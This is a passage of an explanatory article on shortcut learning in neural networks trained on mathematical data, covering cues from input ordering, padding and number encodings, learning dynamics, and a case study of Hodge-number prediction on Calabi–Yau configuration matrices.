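# Shortcut learning from the ordering and formatting of inputs in neural networks trained on mathematical tasks

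## What is a shortcut, and how can the way a problem is written give away its answer?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model reaches high accuracy by a rule other than the one its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many known failures under this name and defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. Most of the familiar cases come from images and text, such as a network that recognises cows by the grass they usually stand on and misses a cow on a beach. Networks trained on mathematical problems also take shortcuts, often by using clues in the notation, such as the order of a matrix's rows, the zeros that pad a small matrix to a standard size, or the last digit of a number.

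### Supervised training and its vocabulary

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised training, its builders supply examples that each pair an input with a target, the value the network should output. Williamson (2023), in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, describes the task as finding a good approximation to a function φ, given a large number of its values. The weights start out random, so the first outputs have no relation to φ. A loss function measures the distance between outputs and targets, and gradient descent changes the weights step by step to reduce it. The loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give the same answers for different reasons get the same loss.

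Researchers normally keep some of the known values out of training and use them as a test set. Accuracy on test examples that come from the same process as the training examples is called in-distribution accuracy, and most papers report it first.

A network takes in only numbers or tokens (symbols from a fixed vocabulary), so someone has to choose an encoding, which is a rule for writing each mathematical object in that form. For example, the integer 160 becomes the three digits 1, 6, 0 in base 10 and the two digits 5, 10 in base 30.

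A cue is any feature of the written input that helps to predict the target in a given dataset. An artefact is a cue that exists only because of how someone generated, sorted, padded or encoded the data. A shortcut is a rule learned by a model that scores well on data like the training data but is not the intended function, and that fails once the cue it relies on disappears or changes. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly separates properties of the data from properties of the trained model. It calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature irrelevant to the task, and it uses the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. A spurious correlation can be perfect, as the next example shows.

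### Three integers in ascending order

Suppose the task is to output the largest of three distinct integers between 1 and 10. There are 120 ways to choose the three integers. Suppose also that the dataset contains each choice once, written in ascending order, so that one example is the list (2, 5, 9) with target 9. The rule "output the last number" is then correct on all 120 lists.

Shuffling each list at random lowers the rule's expected accuracy to one third. For example, the integers 2, 5 and 9 have six possible orderings, and 9 comes last in two of them. Over all 720 ordered lists, the rule is right on 240.

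The six orderings of 2, 5 and 9 form an orbit, which is the set of all inputs that represent the same object and can be reached from one another by allowed rewritings. Here an allowed rewriting g is any rearrangement of the three positions. A function f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x and every allowed g. The maximum is invariant, but the last-entry rule is not, since it outputs 2, 5 and 9 twice each on this orbit. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that invariance is useful for collections whose order has no meaning, because an invariant function is certain to give the same output whichever arbitrary order the elements are stored in.

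Aslan, Platt and Sheard (2022), in *Group invariant machine learning by fundamental domain projections*, use ascending order as their first example of a consistent way to pick one representative, called a canonical form, from each orbit. They note that the values of an invariant function on one representative per orbit determine it everywhere. The ascending catalogue is therefore complete in the sense that anyone who knows that order is irrelevant can work out the target for all 720 lists from its 120 entries. An ordinary network does not have this invariance built in, so the training data do not constrain what it does with the other 600 lists, and the function it learns will in general not be invariant.

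"Order" here means the arrangement of elements within one input. The order in which a network sees its training examples is a separate subject, though it can also have large effects. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on identical modular-arithmetic data and reached 99.5% test accuracy with two fixed sequences of examples, compared with 0.30% with random shuffling.

An ordinary test set cannot show whether a network has learned the last-entry rule. If the builders train on 96 of the 120 lists and test on the remaining 24, those 24 are also in ascending order, so the last entry of each is its maximum. A different random split or a larger catalogue of ascending lists would not help, because the two rules give the same answer on every ascending list.

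| Rule | Accuracy on the 120 ascending lists | Accuracy on all 720 ordered lists |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Report the last entry | 100% | 33.3% |
| Report the larger of the last two entries | 100% | 66.7% |
| Report the largest entry | 100% | 100% |

A network that followed the third rule in the table would score twice as well on shuffled lists as one that read only the last position. An observer might conclude that it had mostly learned to find the maximum, even though it would still ignore the first entry. Comparing the two columns, which is the idea behind the shuffling test, therefore shows that a network depends on order, but not which rule it follows.

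The last-entry rule would always return the maximum if every user sorted the list in ascending order before submitting it. It counts as a shortcut because the intended function covers lists in any order.

### Clever Hans and the general account

The standard illustration of the problem is Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by a retired schoolmaster named Wilhelm von Osten. Hans tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that when he and von Osten each whispered one number to the horse, so that nobody present knew the sum, Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the questioners knew the sum, he got 29 of 31. With large blinders on, he answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made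 without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could also produce wrong answers on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

Researchers now use the horse's name, Clever Hans, for the same pattern in software. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an image classifier with excellent test accuracy on horses and found that it relied mainly on a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse". A second model recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the image borders to make the inputs square. Padding matters for mathematical data too, because people who build a network with a fixed input size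 have to pad small matrices in much the same way.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, as a toy example of the different rules a network can learn from the same data. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere.

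From this they developed a classification of decision rules that closely fits the three-integer task. Some rules, such as "always answer 10", fail even on the training data. Others, such as a stored table of the 96 training lists, solve only the training data. This is overfitting, and an ordinary test set reveals it. Shortcuts also pass the ordinary test, and fail only on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on those data too. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a shortcut cannot be distinguished from the intended rule as long as all test data come from the same source as the training data. Why training so often produces the shortcut when both rules are available is a separate question, more about the learning process than the data.

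Researchers have been slow to act on this point. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that validation and test sets still often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so models that rely on them keep scoring well during model selection and evaluation. They also complain that research communities study the same problem under different names and seldom cite one another.

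### Where the cues come from

Cues in mathematical datasets come mainly from conventions of the catalogue, true but partial mathematical facts, and traces left by the program that generated the examples.

Ascending order in the list of integers is a convention with no mathematical content. A research example is the catalogue of complete intersection Calabi–Yau manifolds, geometric spaces of interest in string theory, which records each space as a matrix of integers. *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021) gives as a typical labelled example the matrix with rows (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3), whose target is 19. This target is a Hodge number, an integer that describes the topology of the space. Exchanging rows or columns changes neither the space nor its Hodge number. Yet when Aslan and colleagues permuted rows and columns at random, accuracy fell for every network they compared except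 one with invariance built into its layers. They took this as a sign that the original matrices were already in a systematic order.

A partial mathematical fact is a different kind of cue because it is true of the objects themselves, and the encoding only makes it easy to read. In the three-integer task, if the integers can be any positive numbers written in decimal, a longer string of digits always means a larger number. A rule that compares lengths is correct whenever one string is longer than the other two, but it cannot pick an answer when the longest strings tie.

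*Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) reports a similar case. In base 10, the last digit of a number shows whether it is divisible by 2, 5 or 10. A small transformer, a type of network designed for sequences of tokens, learned to output the greatest common divisor of two integers below one million. It was right on 84.7% of random pairs, even though it could correctly produce only 13 of the divisors from 1 to 100, because small divisors are by far the most common among random pairs. For pairs whose greatest common divisor was 15, it answered 5, the only prime factor of 15 that the last digits reveal.

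A partial fact about an input can help predict one part of a target and be useless for the rest. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise n is squarefree, and μ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, against about 41% of even ones. Guessing "squarefree" for every odd number and "not squarefree" for every even one is therefore right about 70% of the time, compared with about 61% for always guessing "squarefree". In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained small transformers to predict μ(n) and whether n is squarefree. According to the summary of those experiments in *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026), networks given the remainders of n modulo a set of primes predicted squarefreeness with non-trivial accuracy but struggled to beat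 guessing on μ. Beating the baseline on squarefreeness is thus weak evidence that a network can predict μ.

The third source is the program that generates the problems. Suppose a programmer decides to shuffle each list to avoid the danger of sorted lists. To ensure that the intended answer is the largest entry, the program draws it from 50 to 99, draws the other two integers from 1 to 49, and puts the three in random order. The rule "report the entry that is 50 or more" is right on every list the program generates. It fails on (3, 12, 20), where no entry qualifies, and on (60, 70, 80), where all of them do. Shuffling cannot expose this rule because it depends on the entries' values, not their positions.

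Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from a given set of facts and rules. They trained BERT, an early language model, on puzzles from one sampling program. It was almost perfect on new puzzles from that program, but far worse on puzzles that a second program drew from the same space of problems. Counting the rules in a puzzle was enough to predict the answer better than chance. This cue comes only partly from the program. Zhang and colleagues argue that the correlation is inherent in logic, because an extra rule can make more statements provable but can never make a provable statement unprovable. They therefore expect it to appear in almost any dataset not built specifically to avoid it.

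*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such inherent cues world-induced and contrasts them with sampling-induced cues, which arise from how people collect data. A dataset builder can remove sampling-induced cues, such as sorting conventions and number ranges, by rewriting the generating program. The link between last digits and divisibility by 5 is a theorem about base 10, so the builder can only choose an encoding that makes it less obvious.

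### Why mathematics is a good place to study shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues note that the intended solution to most complex problems is nearly impossible to formalise. For example, nobody can write down the function that takes a photograph and returns "cow". Mathematical targets usually have exact definitions, so an investigator can establish the right answer for any input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set. This allowed Charton to describe his network's mistakes as completely as its successes. For almost every pair of integers, the network output the largest common divisor that appeared on a short learned list. Some exactly defined targets still take a lot of computation. Hodge numbers are an example, which is one reason people train networks to predict them.

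Investigators can also often specify exactly which rewritings of a mathematical problem preserve its answer. For images, this takes judgement, since a small rotation leaves a handwritten 6 a 6 but half a turn makes it a 9. Three integers, by contrast, have six orderings, all with the same maximum. A matrix with 12 rows and 15 columns has 12! × 15! combined row and column permutations, about 6 × 10²⁰. That is too many to try, but all of them leave the Hodge number unchanged, so if a network's output changes under any of them, at least one of its two answers is wrong.

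## Why does training find the cue before the rule?

The last-entry rule and the intended rule have the same loss on the ascending lists, so which one a network learns must depend on the path that training takes. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest from their current values. The network tends to learn rules that need only a small change in a few weights first, and each rule it learns reduces the errors that drive later steps.

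### How a cue weakens the signal for the rule

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples with a yes-or-no target, and a cue at one fixed position in the input gives the right answer on 95% of them and the wrong answer on the other 500. The intended rule is right on all 10,000 but depends on many positions. The network assigns a probability p to the correct answer, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p. For each example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's score has size 1 − p, which is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.05 when it gives the correct answer a probability of 95%.

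Changing the weights at the cue's position improves the predictions immediately. Learning the rule requires many weights to change together, and changing one alone may barely help. A network that uses only the cue does best by predicting the cue's answer with 95% confidence, which lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.20. To see how much signal then remains for learning the rule, suppose the network also contains a unit that already computes the rule's answer. The total push on that unit's weight is as follows.

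| Source of the push | At the start | Once the network trusts the cue at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 examples that agree with the cue | 4,750 | 475 |
| 500 examples that contradict it | 250 | 475 |
| Total | 5,000 | 950 |

The total push falls by 81%, and half of what remains comes from the 500 exceptions. If the cue is right on every example, as with the ascending lists, confidence in it can keep rising, and at 99.9% confidence the total push is down to 10.

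The network learns the cue first only because the cue is easy to read from the input. If the network already had one unit that computed the rule and another that detected the cue, the rule's weight would start with a push of 5,000 and the cue's with 4,500, because the examples that are exceptions to the cue push its weight the other way.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It shows that when two features each identify a class with certainty, but one appears in all of the class's examples and the other in only some, the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the effect with a small network that separates two groups of points in a plane. The network used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the groups. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight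 line was enough, it used only the horizontal coordinate.

Models can also learn shortcuts without starvation. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) gives a linear example in which a feature predicts the target perfectly and the conditions of the starvation theory don't hold. Ordinary training with cross-entropy still produced a model that scored below chance on the test data. Its loss fell on the test examples where the shortcut works and stayed high on the rest. With a different loss function, the same linear model relied on the perfect feature, so the choice of loss is part of the cause.

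### Predictive, or easy to read?

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, adopts two terms from earlier work by Hermann and colleagues. The predictivity of a feature is the share of examples on which it matches the target. Its availability is the ease with which a network can extract it. Researchers have no agreed formula for availability, so Paren controls it with parity problems. Each feature is a string of d bits, and the answer depends on whether a hidden half of those bits contains an odd number of ones. There are 2 possible hidden halves when d is 2, 252 when d is 10 and 3,432 when d is 14. Knowing some of the relevant bits gives no hint of the answer until the last one is known. (The sign of the Möbius function, which networks struggle to predict, is also a parity.)

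In one experiment, Paren combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. If the weak features err independently, a majority vote of the five is right only about 68% of the time. Paren trained a transformer and a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) on 8,000 examples. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in most settings they struggled to use the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits. When the whole input was a single parity feature, both learned it at up to 16 bits from the same number of examples and in a tenth of the training steps.

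A cue can therefore interfere with learning a rule even when it is far less than 95% reliable. The rule count in Zhang and colleagues' logic puzzles is one of these weaker cues. Part of the difficulty in Paren's experiment may have come from the longer input, since each weak feature adds bits. The two-bit weak features were the shortest and the easiest to read, yet they interfered least.

Of the two architectures, transformers handled unreliable features better but failed sooner as features got longer. This combination suits mathematical data poorly, because the intended rule is often both exact and complicated. Paren warns against comparing the two directly, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings. Depth may also matter. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Hermann and colleagues found a stronger shortcut bias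 in non-linear networks, particularly deeper ones.

An older experiment made all the cues equally predictive, so that only ease of reading could determine which one a network used. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of the four was enough to give the label. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the cues disagreed. All three architectures followed colour, with close to 100% accuracy when colour defined the correct label. When another cue defined it, two of the architectures scored 33.3%, which is chance for three labels. The preference for colour held across ten random starting points, and when the researchers left colour out, the networks followed size.

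Scimeca and colleagues also measured how large a network had to be to learn each cue. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This matches the order in which networks preferred the cues. Their explanation is that far more of the weight settings that fit the training data correspond to simple rules than to complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. When they disturbed the weights of a network that relied on orientation and trained it again, larger disturbances led it to rely on colour.

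This preference for simple functions, known as simplicity bias, depends partly on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes training on collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. A network with ReLU, the standard activation function (the non-linear step between layers), relied mostly on the digit. Two learned activation functions shifted the preference towards one image or the other. Which cue a network learns to use therefore does not depend on gradient descent alone. But even the network steered towards photographs recognised them less well than one trained without the competing digits.

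### How many examples it takes

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when more data helps. They treat learning as compression and assign each rule a total cost in bits on N examples:

cost = (bits to describe the rule) + N × (average bits to encode each answer, given the rule's prediction)

A cue takes fewer bits to describe than the intended rule, but correcting its errors adds bits for every example, while a rule that is always right needs no corrections. If a cue is right 95% of the time, its errors add about 0.29 bits per example, so a rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. If the cue is right 99% of the time, this takes about 12,400 examples. With a perfect cue, such as the last entry of an ascending list, the rule's total description is always longer.

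Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured images of handwritten digits, with colour as the simple cue and the digit's shape as the intended one. They also added watermarks, which predicted the label better than shape did but took many examples to learn. Across their experiments, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a jump. More data can also do harm, since the networks relied on shape with moderate amounts of data but switched to the watermarks with more. Similarly, generating more problems with a flawed generator may give a network enough examples to learn the generator's subtler traces.

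The theory assumes that training finds the simplest rule, but this happens only if training runs for enough steps. In Paren's experiments with 18-bit parity, a transformer trained for 10,000 steps reached 76% test accuracy with 8,000 examples, but only 50% with 80,000. With the larger set, it was barely above chance even on the training examples. Training on the larger set for 100,000 steps raised test accuracy to 100%.

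A network can also learn a cue from a few examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 to 60,000 images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points. For the most conspicuous pattern, random noise spread over the whole image, one to three marked training images were enough to clearly increase this count. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. On one dataset of handwritten digits, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the trained networks.

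This seems to conflict with gradient starvation, in which frequent features hold back rare ones, but here no training image of another class carried the pattern, so training had no examples that would weaken the association. In a simplified linear model, Yang and colleagues found that the effect appears abruptly once the share of examples with the pattern rises above zero, provided the pattern is strong compared with the noise. Smaller patterns generally had weaker effects. With natural backgrounds such as autumn scenery, ten examples made a significant difference in five of nine trials. The experiments cover only images, so they give a reason to check a mathematical dataset for rare formatting quirks but don't show how much damage such quirks do.

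### The order in which transformers learn digits

Children learn to add from the right, because each column needs the carry from the column before it. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a million sums of four numbers between 0 and 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. They tracked the error on each digit of the answer and found that the networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units.

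The experimenters then reversed the output, so that the network had to write 0471. It could now produce the units digit first and work upwards with the carries, as people do. It still learned the thousands digit first, and it learned more slowly overall than with the plain format.

Zhao and colleagues explain the order by how much information a single input digit gives about the sum. The leading digit of a number helps predict the sum's size. If the first number is below 100, the sum averages about 1,550, and if it is 900 or more, about 2,450. But they prove that no single input digit gives any information about the sum's hundreds, tens or units digit. The units digit of one number, for example, doesn't help predict the units digit of the sum, because the other three numbers can shift it to any value with equal probability. The digits in a column become informative only once the carry out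 of that column is known. The training loss dropped sharply when the network's predictions began to reflect these dependencies.

One experiment tested whether the digits learned later depend on those learned earlier by replacing the thousands digit of each reversed answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The network failed to learn any of the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. It also failed when the answers were correct but the thousands digit was left out of the loss, which rules out noisy labels as the main cause. In this task, learning the easy correlation is a step towards learning the full rule, unlike in gradient starvation, where the network learns the correlation instead of the rule.

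The networks learned digits in a different order when they multiplied a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. They learned the units digit early, while accuracy also spread from the highest digit towards the lower ones. This fits the same explanation, since the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the product's size depends mostly on their leading digits.

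From these results, Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that training fits the most accessible correlations first, even when they match the human procedure poorly. They call this a hypothesis because their measurements do not show how a network represents carries internally. Networks learned the digits of a sum in the same order with different random seeds and at ten times the size, as did a pretrained language model with a billion weights. But in a variant with a different attention scheme, the units digit eventually overtook the tens digit, and with two other ways of encoding position, the network had not learned the units digit after two million steps.

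Learning the easy correlations first does not always end in a shortcut. Networks that added four numbers with over 97% accuracy on ordinary sums still scored 95.2% on sums chosen to have the largest possible carry in every column. By contrast, networks trained to sort four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9999 were perfect on new lists of the same kind, but their accuracy fell below 10% on lists with one number each of one, two, three and four digits, such as 15, 4, 5303, 920. Fewer than two in 100,000 uniformly drawn lists look like that, so errors on them hardly affected the training loss.

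### Learning a rule entry that training never showed

Gray (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*. The first experiment uses a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. Here, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1. Gray removed the training signal for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns wherever it occurred. Methods that predict from similar examples then get that pattern wrong. For example, if the pattern is 000, its closest neighbours 100, 010 and 001 all produce 1, but the correct output is 0.

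A two-layer transformer could still recover the missing entry, and did so in 8 of 80 runs with short training. With longer training, it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs on the six patterns that none of the short runs had recovered.

The second experiment used chains of two operations on integers from 0 to 63. The operations were bitwise XOR, OR, AND, NOR and NAND, and left and right shifts by one bit. The network was given the inputs and result of a chain and had to identify the two operations, then apply them to a new number. Gray held out one of the 49 possible pairs at a time and trained on the other 48. Accuracy on the held-out pair averaged 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%. The best method based on similarity averaged 4.3%. On pairs seen in training, the network scored between 88% and 94%.

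The gap between seen and held-out pairs shows that the network had not learned the general rule. The information it needed was in the data, since a program that estimated a table for each operation from the training chains and then tried every pair scored over 99% on all seven held-out pairs reported for it.

Gray attributes part of the gap to shortcuts that some operations allow. The best pair, XOR followed by OR, shares a lot of structure with the training chains. A right shift followed by XOR reached only 28.2%. The right shift discards the last binary digit, so 44 and 45 both become 22, and a network can fit the training examples with an approximate version of the operation. Lost information cannot fully explain this score, because a left shift within six bits also discards a digit, and AND followed by a left shift scored 55.3%. Pairs of closely related operations, such as NAND with NOR,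 scored lowest, which Gray attributes to their similar truth tables.

The two papers are compatible because they address different questions. Zhao and colleagues describe what a network learns first when every digit has a target and easy correlations lower the loss. Gray shows what a transformer can learn when it can't rely on similarity to known examples but the loss still penalises wrong guesses indirectly. In the automaton, the network predicted four successive time steps, so a wrong value for the hidden pattern caused errors in later predictions, which the loss did count. Gray removed this indirect penalty in a version with a more complicated rule and eight hidden patterns out of 32. Accuracy on the hidden patterns fell from 96.7% to 63.1%, about the same as the 62.5% from always giving their most common output.

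## What happens when the rows and columns of a mathematical catalogue are shuffled?

The catalogue of complete intersection Calabi–Yau threefolds lists 7,890 spaces, each described by a matrix. The order of the rows and columns is only a choice made by the catalogue's compilers. Most of the networks that Aslan and colleagues compared did much worse after the rows and columns were randomly permuted. This alone does not prove that the networks had learned a shortcut. Permuting a matrix also does not change its size, which is another cue.

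### What the catalogue records

String theory needs ten dimensions, but we observe only four. Physicists use Calabi–Yau threefolds, which have six real dimensions, as candidates for the other six. Each space in this catalogue is the set of common solutions to a few polynomial equations. The unknowns are coordinates on several projective spaces, which are standard spaces that exist in every dimension.

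A configuration matrix has one row for each projective space and one column for each equation. Each entry is the degree of that equation in that space's coordinates. In the matrix with rows (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3), the first equation has degree 1 in the first space's coordinates and degree 3 in the second's, and does not involve the third's. Each row must add up to one more than the dimension of its projective space, which makes the result a Calabi–Yau space. The row sums are 2, 3 and 3, so the projective spaces have dimensions 1, 2 and 2. These total five, and each of the two equations removes one, leaving three complex dimensions, or six real ones.

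Exchanging two rows only changes the order of the projective spaces, and exchanging two columns only changes the order of the equations. Erbin and Finotello (2021) point out in *Machine learning for complete intersection Calabi–Yau manifolds* that this relabelling does not change the solutions.

The matrices have between 1 and 12 rows and between 1 and 15 columns. Researchers pad them with zeros, usually below and to the right, until each matrix is 12 by 15. The example has 6 entries of its own, and the other 174 are padding.

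The usual target is the Hodge number h^{1,1}, which counts the independent ways to change the sizes within a space while keeping it Calabi–Yau. It takes 18 values between 0 and 19. The value 0 is an artefact which, according to *The Calabi-Yau Landscape* (2018), only marks trivial cases, such as the product of three tori. The catalogue has 22 such product spaces.

### Four networks, before and after

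Aslan and colleagues trained each network on half of the matrices and tested it on the other half. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Network | Original matrices | Permuted matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer perceptron (MLP) | 55.4% ± 1.5 | 39.5% ± 2.9 |
| MLP with pre-processing | 85.8% ± 0.9 | 41.7% ± 8.6 |
| Inception network | 97.0% ± 0.9 | 84.4% ± 11.7 |
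| Invariant MLP | 89.5% ± 2.9 | 91.4% ± 2.3 |

Aslan and colleagues give the target as the first Hodge number, h^{1,1}, in their text, but as the second, h^{2,1}, in the table's caption. The scores show that the text is right, since Erbin and Finotello, who designed the Inception network, reached 97% to 99% on h^{1,1} and only about 50% on h^{2,1}.

The MLP with pre-processing lost more than half of its accuracy on the permuted matrices. Its 30-percentage-point lead over the plain MLP on the original matrices almost disappeared, so nearly all of that lead depended on the order of the rows and columns.

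The Inception network lost less accuracy, but its results on permuted matrices varied widely between runs. Eight runs at 90% and two at 62% would give almost exactly the reported average of 84.4% and the reported spread, so the network may usually perform well on permuted matrices but occasionally fail to train. Its design may also help. Erbin and Finotello modelled it on an image-recognition network, but gave it filters that each span a whole row or column. The same filter weights apply to every row, so the network does not have to learn separately how to process a row in each of the 12 positions, although its last layer still depends on position.

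Permuting should not affect the invariant MLP, and with these spreads a rise of 1.9 points could easily be due to chance. Its score also shows that the permuted matrices still contain enough information to get at least 91% of the answers right.

### What the drop shows

Aslan and colleagues permuted the matrices before training, so every score in the right-hand column comes from a network trained from scratch on permuted data. The comparison therefore measures how well each design learns with and without the original order, not how a network trained on the original catalogue would perform on a permuted matrix.

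Their inference that the catalogue has a systematic order is sound. If its rows and columns had already been in random order, permuting them would have produced the same kind of dataset, and accuracy would have changed only by chance. Erbin and Finotello also describe the entries as partially ordered, and note that people who compile such catalogues often impose an order on the coefficients to choose among equivalent matrices.

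Part of the drop could come from scattering the padding, even if the order of the real rows did not matter. Aslan and colleagues define the permutations on the full 12 by 15 array, so a permuted array can have its rows of zeros anywhere, while the original arrays all have their zeros on the same sides. Permuting only the real rows and columns would separate the two effects.

Even if the order of the real rows is responsible, the drop has two possible explanations. The networks may have lost a cue. If larger entries tend to come first, for example, the number in one fixed corner of the array can help to predict h^{1,1}. The problem may also have become harder to learn, because the network has to give the same answer for a huge number of arrangements of each matrix but is trained on only one of them. Both can be true, since a fixed order makes a problem easier partly by making individual positions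 informative.

Erbin and Finotello considered adding permuted copies of the matrices to their training data, but decided that this would not help because the entries are partially ordered. Their decision is reasonable if the goal is accuracy on the rest of the same list, where the test matrices follow the same order. But without permuted copies, training did not penalize the network for relying on that order.

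### Counting the rows

Permuting the rows and columns does not remove the cue given by the number of rows. Each projective space contributes one adjustable size to the Calabi–Yau space inside it. If the Calabi–Yau space has no other adjustable sizes, h^{1,1} equals the number of rows, and mathematicians call the matrix favourable. In the original list, 4,874 of the 7,890 matrices (61.8%) are favourable. A later classification contains favourable matrices for 99.1% of the spaces, with up to 15 rows and 18 columns.

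You can still find the number of rows in a padded matrix by counting the rows that aren't all zeros, because a real row always adds up to at least 2. Erbin and Finotello found that this count was by far the most important of the simple features they computed from the matrices. They also trained a range of models to predict h^{1,1} from this count alone or from the whole matrix.

| Model and input | Original list | Favourable list |
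|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, number of rows only | 63% | 100% |
| Linear regression, whole matrix | 51% | 95% |
| Random forest (many decision trees), whole matrix | 55% | 89% |
| Fully connected network, whole matrix | 77% | 97% |
| Convolutional network, whole matrix | 94% | 99% |
| Inception network, whole matrix | 99% | 99% |

On the original list, linear regression did better with this one number than with all 180 entries. The first neural network for this task, from 2017, did worse than both regressions. Its published accuracy included the training examples, and Erbin and Finotello give a corrected figure of 37%. Aslan and colleagues got 55.4% from the same design (the plain MLP in their table), still less than row counting achieves.

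On the favourable list, an accuracy of 99% is almost no evidence of what a network has learned, since counting rows does at least as well. Accuracy on the original list is more informative. To reach 97% overall, a network that is right on every favourable matrix must also be right on about 92% of the others, where counting rows fails. If it makes mistakes on favourable matrices, it needs an even higher score on the rest. The Inception network had therefore learned much more than the row count. For the MLP with pre-processing, the same calculation gives a minimum accuracy of 63% on the other matrices in the original list. For the plain MLP, it gives no minimum.

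The row count also helps to explain the drop in accuracy after permutation. Counting rows still gives the right answer for about 62% of the permuted matrices, but both ordinary MLPs scored only about 40% on them, even though they could have learned this rule from the permuted training data. The loss of a cue through permutation cannot explain why they scored lower than a rule that was still available, so at least part of the problem for these two networks was that permuted matrices are harder to learn from.

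Whether row counting is a shortcut or real mathematics depends on the task. For a favourable matrix, h^{1,1} provably equals the number of rows, so a mathematician would count them too. Row counting also passes the usual test of invariance, because permuting a matrix doesn't change its number of rows. But two matrices can describe the same space without being permutations of each other. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 3) stands for two equations in the product of a three-dimensional and a two-dimensional projective space. The first equation has degree 2 and involves only the three-dimensional space, where its solutions form a quadric surface, which is the same as a product of two projective lines. The whole space can therefore also be described by a matrix with three rows and one column, with entries 2, 2 and 3. Its h^{1,1} is 3, but counting rows gives 2 for the first matrix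 and 3 for the second.

If the intended function takes any configuration matrix and returns the Hodge number of the space, row counting is a shortcut, because it fails when the matrix is rewritten in this way. The last digit of a number is a similar cue, since it reveals only some of the number's divisors. The later classification made the row-count cue much stronger by raising the number of favourable matrices by nearly 3,000. The rule still has exceptions there. The matrix with rows (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3) has h^{1,1} = 19, as *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* explains, but no matrix in the favourable list has more than 15 rows.

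The other Hodge number, h^{2,1}, has no such simple rule. Linear regression on the number of rows predicted it correctly for 8% of the original list, and the best network reached about 50%. In *Deep Learning Calabi-Yau four folds with hybrid and recurrent neural network architectures*, Dao (2024) still described accurate prediction of h^{2,1} for threefolds as an open problem. High accuracy on h^{1,1} is therefore weak evidence that a network can determine the topology of a space from its matrix.

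### Multiplication tables of groups

Size can reveal the answer in other padded datasets too. He and Kim (2019), in *Learning Algebraic Structures*, trained classifiers on Cayley tables, the multiplication tables of finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a multiplication that obeys a few rules, and the table of a group with n elements has n rows and n columns. One task was to recognise simple groups, which cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers cannot be factored into smaller numbers.

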